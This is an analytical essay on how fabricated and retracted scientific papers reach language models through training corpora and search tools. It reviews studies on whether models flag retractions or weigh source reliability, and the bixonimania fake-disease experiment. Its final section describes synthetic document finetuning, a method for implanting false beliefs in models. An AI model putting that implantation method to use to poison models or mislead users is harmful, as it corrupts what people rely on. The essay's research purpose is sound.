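Scholarly papers have long been a standard part of published training corpora. In the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, papers from PubMed Central made up about 14% of the text and arXiv papers about 9%. Dolma, a later corpus from Ai2, has about three trillion tokens, and its scientific component, peS2o, accounts for roughly 2% of them, or 42 billion words. The scholarly share is smaller than in the Pile mainly because Dolma contains much more web text.

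The 1.8 million arXiv papers that Xu and colleagues kept contain about 30 billion tokens, or 1% of a corpus the size of Dolma, so arXiv can't dominate pretraining data by volume. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, write that its contents "dominate LLM pretraining corpora", which may be true in comparison with other preprint servers. They left arXiv out of a test of AI-generated research ideas because they thought models had already trained on its papers.

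Even a small share of a training corpus can strongly affect what a model learns about a narrow subject. Few web pages mention any particular microRNA, so nearly everything a model learns about it may come from a few dozen papers.

Fabricated papers can also enter through general web crawls, since open-access journals and preprint servers are websites. The filters for crawled pages mostly screen out spam, repetition, adult content and bad writing, so a page from a journal's website would normally pass.

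Publishers also sell their text directly to AI companies. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay an initial $10 million for access to its content and data. The same year, Wiley reported selling rights to books to an unnamed technology company for $23 million. A publisher knows which of its papers it has retracted and could exclude or mark them. The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether publishers do this.

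OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of leading commercial models don't publish the contents of their training corpora. They may remove retracted papers, or they may use filters much like those of peS2o. Open corpora show what standard methods let through, but they can't establish that any particular commercial model trained on a given paper.

### Retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia counted retracted papers in the training corpus peS2o. The study searched the corpus's second version for the titles and years of 38,422 papers from the Retraction Watch database that journals had retracted before December 2022. That version's main training set stops at the end of November 2022, so in principle its builders could have known about nearly all of these retractions.

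The search produced 12,651 matches. Correcting for false matches gives an estimate of 12,229 retracted papers (95% interval 11,694 to 12,470), about one in three of the papers searched for. In health and biology, the share was 48%.

In a sample of 145 retracted papers, 79% (interval 72% to 85%) had no mention of their retraction in the corpus.

The retraction notices often give several reasons. Gracia counted them as follows.

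| Reason in the notice | Share of the 12,651 matches |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

These categories can overlap, and most of them don't show that a paper was fabricated. The 22% also includes papers with rigged peer review, which may report real results.

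The study has several weaknesses. Gracia had set a standard for the title matching in advance, and it failed, with only 25 of 30 test matches correct. Gracia then kept the same rule and measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct, and used that rate to adjust the total:

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

The adjustment corrects for false matches but not for missed ones. The search also left out papers with short or non-unique titles, so the true number is probably higher.

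Claude did all the reading and judging, and further sessions of the same model checked the results. No person reviewed the retraction cases. This matters more for the 79%, which depends on recognising a mention of a retraction, than for the count, which depends mainly on whether two titles match. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which is developing the measurement tool used in the study, and has a commercial interest in finding uncorrected errors. However, the study discloses its failed controls and lost bets, and its data and scripts are public.

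The count applies to one version of one corpus. Ai2's *peS2o* repository already contained a third version when Gracia ran the search. Gracia's tests also did not trace any model's answers to the datasets.

Gracia found the same pattern in official documents that contained honest mistakes. In a dataset of European Union law, 1,989 of 2,082 passages that the EU had corrected (95.5%) still had the original error. A large web crawl contained at least 124 of 1,764 errors that had been corrected, and for 113 of those, the confirmed copy was on a site not run by the EU. Copies on other sites can therefore outlast a correction, just as a stored copy of KPMG's report outlasted its withdrawal.

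### Papers that nobody has retracted

If 22% of the estimated 12,229 retracted papers in peS2o involved mills or manipulated review, the corpus contains about 2,700 such papers. That is 0.007% of its 38.97 million documents, or about one in 14,400.

To estimate how many fabricated papers the corpus contains, including those that nobody has caught, we have to assume a rate:

fabricated documents = assumed rate × 38.97 million

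| Assumed rate of fabrication | Fabricated documents | Documents for each retracted mill paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39,000 | 14 |
| 1% | 390,000 | 144 |
| 5% | 1,950,000 | 722 |

If 1% of the corpus is fabricated, deleting every retracted mill paper would reduce that share to 0.993%. Even if the share were 0.1%, well below any of the estimates for biomedicine, more than nine in ten fabricated papers would remain.

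No one has measured the rate for a corpus like peS2o. The corrected estimate for cancer research is 7–10%, and an older estimate for biology and medicine is 3%. But peS2o covers every field from geology to philosophy and includes papers from as far back as 1970, before paper mills existed in their present form. So an average near 1% is more plausible than one near 5%, though the share in some topics must be far higher.

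Later retractions make little difference. Most of the nearly 11,000 Hindawi retractions came after peS2o's cutoff. If the corpus contains a third of those papers, the same share as for earlier retractions, the number of retracted mill papers would more than double, to about 6,400. That is still under 2% of the fabricated documents expected at a 1% fabrication rate.

About 8.3 million of the documents are full papers, averaging roughly 4,400 words, and 30.7 million are only titles and abstracts, averaging roughly 190 words. Full papers therefore make up 86% of the text. A mill paper in an open-access journal can be included in full, while a genuine paper behind a paywall may be included only as an abstract. If mills publish in open-access journals more often than other authors do, fabricated papers will make up a larger share of the words than of the documents.

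### From search index to answer

To reach a model through search, a paper must be indexed and rank highly for a question before a program fetches its text.

Indexing a paper rarely involves checking whether it is true. Some databases admit only journals that meet certain standards, but Google Scholar and general web search engines collect pages automatically. Indexes can at least record retractions. Gracia looked up 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and found 392 marked as retracted. A search tool could use these labels, but only for papers that journals have already retracted.

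Search rankings favour documents that match the question, and many scholarly search engines also favour highly cited ones. But Barnett's study of cancer journals suggested that a high citation count is a poor sign that a paper is genuine. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A ranking that gave extra weight to citations in guidelines as a safeguard would therefore promote some of them.

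Citations also continue after retraction. Gracia found that 212 (53%) of the 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total.

The search program then fetches the text. If it can't open a paywalled article, it may use a free one instead. Many programs also split documents into passages and pass only the most relevant ones to the model. If the word "Retracted" appears only at the top of the first page, the model may not receive it.

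The risk from search results depends heavily on what share of the papers on a topic are fabricated. Suppose a program fetches five papers on a topic at random. If 1% of the papers on that topic are fabricated, the chance of fetching at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. At 10% the chance is 41%, and at 50% it is 97%. Fakes may be the majority of papers on SNHG1 and cancer, so a question about that topic would probably bring some into the prompt. Real search programs rank papers instead of picking them at random, which could make the chance higher or lower.

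### Fabricated papers in Google Scholar

*GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (Haider, Söderström and colleagues, 2024) reports 139 questionable papers, found by searching Google Scholar for stock phrases from ChatGPT's answers, such as "as of my last knowledge update". The count excludes papers with a legitimate reason to contain the phrases. More than half of the 139 were about the environment, health or computing, and many had copies on several websites.

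The search could find only papers whose authors had carelessly left the phrases in, so 139 is a small part of the total. However, the phrases are evidence of AI-written text, not of invented data. The study is therefore better evidence that Google Scholar does not screen out obviously suspect papers than of how many fabricated papers it contains.

Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar also lists works that don't exist, as did Zhao and colleagues. These entries carry less information than a fabricated paper because they have no text to fetch. But a search tool that returns their titles could still give a model an apparently confirmed reference for a claim.

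### The invented disease bixonimania

The clearest case of fabricated papers reaching chatbots was a deliberate experiment. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024.

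The preprints contain obvious signs that they were fabricated. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) calls its 92% accuracy "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up" in the results section, and credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green to red.

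The server, Preprints.org, checks submissions. It received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* on 15 April 2024 and approved it ten days later. The paper would probably have passed peS2o's filters too, since it is in English, long enough and made of ordinary words. A pipeline like ByteDance's would have deleted the funding statement and acknowledgments, which contain some of the paper's jokes, but kept the sentence saying that the paper is made up.

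The dates show how quickly chatbots picked up the invention.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 30 March 2024 | A blog post about bixonimania is online |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT give answers that treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The machine-learning preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The preprint on the supposed trial appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the trial |
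| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the trial preprint |

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine. The trial preprint cannot have contributed to those answers because it didn't exist yet, and the machine-learning preprint could have contributed only to answers from the last few days of the month. The blog posts are the likelier source of any answers before then, so the episode is weaker evidence about academic papers than it first appears.

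The speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the material from the web. For a model to learn about bixonimania in training, its developer would have had to collect the pages, filter them, train on them, test the model and release it, which normally takes months. A search engine can index a page within hours or days. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and routinely searched the web before answering. Since nobody else had used the word "bixonimania", a search for it would have returned almost nothing except the team's own pages.

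Some of the answers might have been guesses, since a chatbot may produce a plausible description of a medical-sounding word it has no information about, and "intriguing and relatively rare" would fit many diseases. Gemini's answer is harder to explain as a guess, because nothing in the name suggests that blue light is the cause. But some of the questions mentioned blue light, and if the one put to Gemini did, it could have taken the cause from there.

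Osmanovic Thunström gives more weight to training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. She also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. Turning off a model's search function could have separated the two explanations. If the model still described the disease correctly, the information must have been in its weights.

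Later answers can't settle the question, because developers could have trained on the pages by then. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told Nature in March 2026 that bixonimania was probably a made-up label, then said a few days later that it was real. The change could have come from different search results, different wording in the question or randomness in how models generate text.

Bixonimania is an unusually clean test of distortion. The disease did not exist before the experiment, so nobody needs a twin model to know that a chatbot would not otherwise have suggested it as a diagnosis. But that also made it unusually easy for the false pages to influence chatbots' answers. Most fabricated papers are about real molecules or treatments, where a search would also return genuine research. Even with bixonimania, when Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested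 conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned blue light.

Scientists also cited the fake research. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, in the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited the preprint about the made-up trial. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the disease look more credible to chatbots, which is plausible but untested.

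Cureus retracted the article in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* the following month for "fabricated and non-authentic content", after Nature reported on the experiment. Before the Cureus retraction, anyone who built a corpus from PubMed Central could have copied the article with no warning attached. If they also removed its reference list, the corpus would contain a peer-reviewed statement that bixonimania exists, with no sign that its only source was a joke. Deleting both preprints from the corpus would not remove that statement.

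## Whether models notice that a paper is unreliable

The third premise of the argument is that language models don't discount fabricated papers. A model needs separate abilities to recall that a journal retracted a paper, to mention the retraction without being asked, and to assess an unflagged paper from its content. It can have one of these abilities without the others.

### Retracted papers as a substitute

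Most tests use retracted papers because researchers rarely have a list of papers they know to be fabricated, but retraction is a rough proxy for fabrication. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) used two language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices by reason and a third to settle their disagreements. Only 1,540 notices (9%) cited fraud, such as invented data or manipulated images. So a model that repeats a finding from a retracted paper may be repeating something true.

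Retraction also leaves a public record from which a model can learn that something was wrong, but a mill paper that nobody has caught has no such record. Researchers tend to test models on famous retractions, while most mill papers are obscure. Models therefore probably do better on the retracted papers in these tests than they would on fabricated papers in general.

### What models know without searching

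Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers and asked whether each had been retracted (*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, 2026). Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without web access. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. They came from a list of the problem articles that had attracted the most attention on social media, so there was a good chance that the training data mentioned them.

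| Model | Identified as retracted | Called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted. Independent guessing at these rates would produce an overlap of about half a paper, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. But the models often got the details wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication, while the journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. When models answered "not retracted", they often wrote that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction. They may have only scanned the abstract, in which case a different prompt could help them recall more of what they had learned.

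Thelwall also ran the models on 34,070 non-retracted articles from eight MDPI journals. When given titles and abstracts, the models falsely said an article had been retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers. When given full texts, they did so in 55 of about 49,000, although nearly half of the full-text responses contained no usable answer.

These false alarms are very rare, but so are retractions. Suppose 120 of 100,000 papers are retracted, roughly the share since 2000. If the models identified 15% of those, they would find 18. At the false-alarm rate for abstracts, they would also wrongly label about 57 sound papers as retracted, so only about one in four of the papers they labeled as retracted would actually be retracted.

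An older test produced many more false alarms. In 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list had 50 retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The difference suggests the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author's reputation. When the team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers had become vaguer, such as "worth double-checking".

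### Whether models mention a retraction unprompted

In 2025, Thelwall and other researchers asked ChatGPT, using the small model GPT-4o mini, to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a concern about reliability. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that most of the scores were high. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether particular claims from the retracted articles were true. It called them likely true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false 1% of the time.

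The 173 retracted articles produced 5,190 of the reports, and ChatGPT gave no warning in any of them. It may have been unable to recognize most of the retractions. But if it could recognize 12% of them, like the weakest model in Thelwall's later test, it could have given a warning in about 620 reports. So either it could recognize a smaller share than that model, or it didn't warn about the retractions it could recognize.

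Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is about a different judgement, whether earlier research has already answered a question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, used 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that the models had not seen. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%.

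All six leading systems had gaps of this kind, from 30 to 90 percentage points. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps. The models also overstated how closely the papers they cited matched a question. In one set of 138 such errors, the models rejected 120 when they checked the cited papers separately.

The result is a reason to doubt that models will give more warnings simply because they have information about more retractions. However, it concerns novelty rather than reliability, and a model might be more likely to mention a retraction than an open question.

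### Tools that can search

A tool with web access can look up a retraction that its model never learned about. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five of the most recently retracted ones. They asked each tool for an overview of each paper's topic, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

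| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in the overview or list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The first column understates how well the tools did on individual questions. If a tool answered each question correctly 88% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would get all five right for about 53% of papers, which is ChatGPT 5's score. The second column may make the tools look better than they were, because a tool that never found the retracted paper received credit for leaving it out. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. But the three tools made for research, at the bottom of the table, did no better than general chatbots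 and probably did worse.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools miss new retractions because they rely on their own databases, which aren't updated often enough. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Elicit used 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the answers mentioned a retraction. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources, so its 2025 results may no longer apply. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which three general chatbots, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok, drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles.

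Small tests by Tay, a librarian, show how AI research tools can fail to warn about a retracted paper. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares a famous retraction with one that had attracted almost no discussion. Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the famous retraction, perhaps because later articles had discussed it, but summarized the obscure paper without a warning. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" tools, which search the open web, found a Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. Undermind gave a warning only when the title in its database contained the word "RETRACTED".

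Tay also uploaded a copy of the obscure paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. ChatGPT and Gemini summarized it without mentioning the stamp. The tests used models from 2025 and covered only two papers, but they show that marking a paper as retracted doesn't guarantee that a model will warn the reader.

### Judging a paper from its content

In a follow-up, Thelwall asked the same three open-weight models whether the MDPI articles contained "clear errors" in their research methods. Across the eight journals, Gemma flagged 97–100% of articles, GPT OSS 58–95% and DeepSeek 58–86%. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the supposed errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible, and both were too complex to settle. A model that flags nearly every article may well flag fabricated ones too, but this barely helps distinguish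 them from the rest.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, statistics that could not be right. In one example, an analyst reports that a company retained 75% of 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The margin of error for a sample of that size should be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

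The correct interval is therefore about 73.3% to 76.7%, nearly 60 times wider than the one reported. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at spotting a p-value too small for the study's design, which no model caught more than 23% of the time. They also criticized every valid claim they reviewed.

The researchers then put the claims into a workplace chat in which three other sources gave different estimates, and asked each model for its own estimate. They measured the analyst's influence as

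influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the scores were 0.48 and 0.58. Claude questioned the impossible confidence interval in 15% of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those cases.

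A prompt that listed the exact checks reduced Claude's score by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe this as blanket scepticism, but Claude's score fell about twice as much for the impossible statistics, so the checklist did help it tell the two apart. Few users could write such a list, because they would have to know in advance what might be wrong. The experiment also used short messages, and a full paper gives a model more to check.

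There is less evidence on full papers. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), models that read studies of microbes and cancer missed nearly all of the 13 contradictions a human evaluator had identified, but GPT-5 found five others that the evaluator had missed. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the most direct test of fabricated work, found that AI reviewers often noted integrity problems in fabricated papers on AI research but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

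A paper's wording may not contain enough evidence to judge confidently whether the paper is reliable. Markowitz matched 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Classifiers that used only the text were right 61–76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Corrected laws, with and without labels

A document can also be wrong without containing any sign of an error, like the uncorrected EU laws that Gracia found in training data. Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected versions of such laws, and tested Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B on them without giving the models any documents.

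Of the 295 answers, 168 matched neither version, and only one of those was an admission of not knowing. The other 127 matched one version, and 57 of them (45%) matched the erroneous one. Because all five models answered the same questions, the uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 60%. The error rate was 53% for corrections to a law's scope and 32% for other corrections. For example, all five models answered that a safety test for plastics that touch food was not mandatory, which matches the original text, but the corrected law requires the test.

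A rate of 45% is close to what choosing between the versions at random would produce. Gracia therefore showed the models both passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When Gracia reversed the order, they chose the same version again for only 44 of 236 pairs.

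Gracia then added a date to each passage and labeled one as the original and the other as the correction. The four larger models now chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy because they almost told the models which passage to choose, but the result still shows that the larger models could use this information when they had it.

These were honest mistakes in legislation, so the 45% does not estimate how often models repeat fabricated research. Gracia tested whether models learn the mistakes from training on the uncorrected laws by comparing a model trained on a legal collection that includes those laws with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the mistakes, it should have given the erroneous version of a passage the higher probability more often than the general model did. Gracia had predicted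 a difference of at least 5 percentage points. Across 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model gave the erroneous version the higher probability 53.0% of the time and the general model 54.6%. This difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction and could easily be due to chance.

The test used an older type of model that fills in missing words, so it doesn't rule out an effect in modern chatbots. But it does show that finding the same error in a dataset and a model's output isn't enough to prove that the dataset caused it.

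### Which sources models trust

If a model can't tell from a paper's content whether it is reliable, it might still judge by the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations. The models tended to prefer facts attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. The study didn't include scientific journals. If the preference for institutions extends to them, models would be more likely to accept a fabricated paper's claims when it carries a journal's name. Repetition could also make models more likely to accept a claim that a paper mill sells in many versions.

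A model can recognize a reliable source without relying on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has a better record of past accuracy. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices shifted towards the source that now had the better record. A shift of 100 points means the model always followed the better record.

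| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Shift after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both recognized the better source every time, but only GPT-6 Sol consistently acted on that judgment. This is the best sign that some newer models handle unreliable sources better than those in most published tests. However, the researchers told the models each source's record, which an uncaught mill paper doesn't come with. GPT-6 Sol was also almost unaffected by whether reports came from independent evidence, while GPT-5.4 was strongly affected. This matters for mill papers because ten papers built on the same invented result are no better evidence than one.

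Other experiments also found large differences between models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer about 1% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 59% of the time when it described the source as 90% reliable. For a Claude model, the rates were about 3% and 20%. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models shifted towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as never right. The two results are compatible because a model can shift towards an answer without choosing it.

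A model told to ignore an unreliable source may still use it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 received one reputable source and one Reddit source, with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. The Reddit material still influenced 61–87% of its summaries, depending on the reputable source used. Models are also poor at reporting what influences them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found little correlation between the paragraphs that models called convincing and those that determined their answers.

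All of these experiments put the sources in the prompt. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked at training instead. They attached one meaningless tag to statements that helped the model answer other training questions, and a different tag to statements that didn't. In later training, the model made more use of new statements with the first tag. A model could learn during training to discount a kind of document if something in the text consistently marks it as unreliable. Tortured phrases might be such a mark, but a fluent paper-mill article in an ordinary journal may have none.

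### The third premise for each route

Whether a model detects that a retrieved paper is unreliable depends on whether a warning reaches the model and whether the task makes the model use it. Gracia's larger models almost always used a clear label when they had to choose between two versions, while the chatbots in Tay's test did not take a warning stamp into account when they only had to summarize. Without a warning, models probably fail to detect most fabricated papers, because although they can find flaws, they rarely look for them when they combine sources. When a search returns only fabricated pages, as with bixonimania, there may be no conflicting source to prompt a check. The main doubt is whether the newest models still behave this way, because nearly all the direct tests used older ones.

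The premise is plausible for training but rests mostly on inference. The models Thelwall tested seldom connected a famous paper with its retraction, and if an unreliable paper was never retracted, there is no retraction for a model to learn about. However, a model that doesn't know a paper was retracted may not have learned the paper's finding either. Closed-book tests of retractions can't distinguish a model that learned only the finding from one that learned neither. Distinguishing them requires experiments in which researchers control which false documents a model trains on.

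## Whether training on false documents changes what a model believes

Outsiders can't trace a commercial model's wrong answer to a fabricated paper, because they don't know what the model trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem with synthetic document finetuning. They write the false documents themselves, train a model on them, and compare it with the original model to measure the distortion.

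### Testing for more than repetition

Suppose a model trains on thousands of documents that say cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. If it then answers "450°F" to a direct question, it may have learned only to finish one kind of sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for deeper effects with three groups of tests in *Believe It or Not*.

Tests of generality check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. For example, a tester might ask for a smart oven's software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Tests of robustness check whether the model maintains the claim when someone disputes it or asks the model to look for mistakes.

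The remaining tests examine the model's internal activity. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations for statements they know to be true or false:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the formula turns that sum into a probability. If a probe trained on ordinary facts also gives a high probability to the false claim about cakes, the model represents the claim much as it represents true statements.

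Any one of these tests can mislead. A model playing a role can use a false claim consistently, and a probe may pick up a difference between sentences that is unrelated to their truth. If a model passes all three kinds of test, that is much stronger evidence that it believes the claim than if it only repeats it.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts in four classes, according to how strongly each one conflicted with what the model had already learned.

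| Class | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
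| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. One description is much like a small fabricated literature. In it, a researcher named Elena Marconi discovers in 2018 that traders unconsciously choose prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. An analysis of 14 million trades then confirms the effect, and brain scans explain it.

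A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the false fact, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then generated ideas for specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and revised them after a round of criticism. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80 per fact. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts, because a model trained only on the false documents tended to bring up the topic in unrelated conversations. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the mixture, usually with one false fact per copy of the model.

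The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning with two other methods. One put the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions that Claude had written. The other, mechanistic editing, directly altered the weights that seem to store a particular association. Claude also judged whether each of the models' answers fitted the true or the false version of the world, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

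### How the trained models behaved

Models trained on the documents used most of the false facts in related tasks. When asked to improve a trading program, the model trained on the Fibonacci documents recommended building the effect into it and cited Marconi's 2018 research as support. A false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Putting the false fact in the prompt worked about as well on these tests. Both methods were weaker on egregiously false facts, and mechanistic editing did poorly throughout.

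The trained models held to the false claims more firmly than the prompted ones when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. In another, they gave the model a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. The trained models typically missed the falsehood unless it was egregious. In a third, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented world, while the prompted ones often gave way.

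Longer reasoning barely changed belief in the false claims either. Slocum and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and varied the length of that reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the final answer was still 450°F. The reasoning switched between the false claim and the true one at most about a tenth of the time.

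The probes gave a more mixed result. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts it already knew, and searched for any pattern in the activations that separated false from true. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

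A probe might detect a falsehood even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have learned to recognise this difference. Still, some models accepted a false fact in one setting and rejected it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

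Most fabricated papers would fall in the classes where training worked best. A paper mill has to get its papers past an editor, so it has little reason to sell ones that contradict basic science. A claim that a little-known molecule affects a cancer pathway is plausible even to many biologists, and a model may have learned nothing that conflicts with it.

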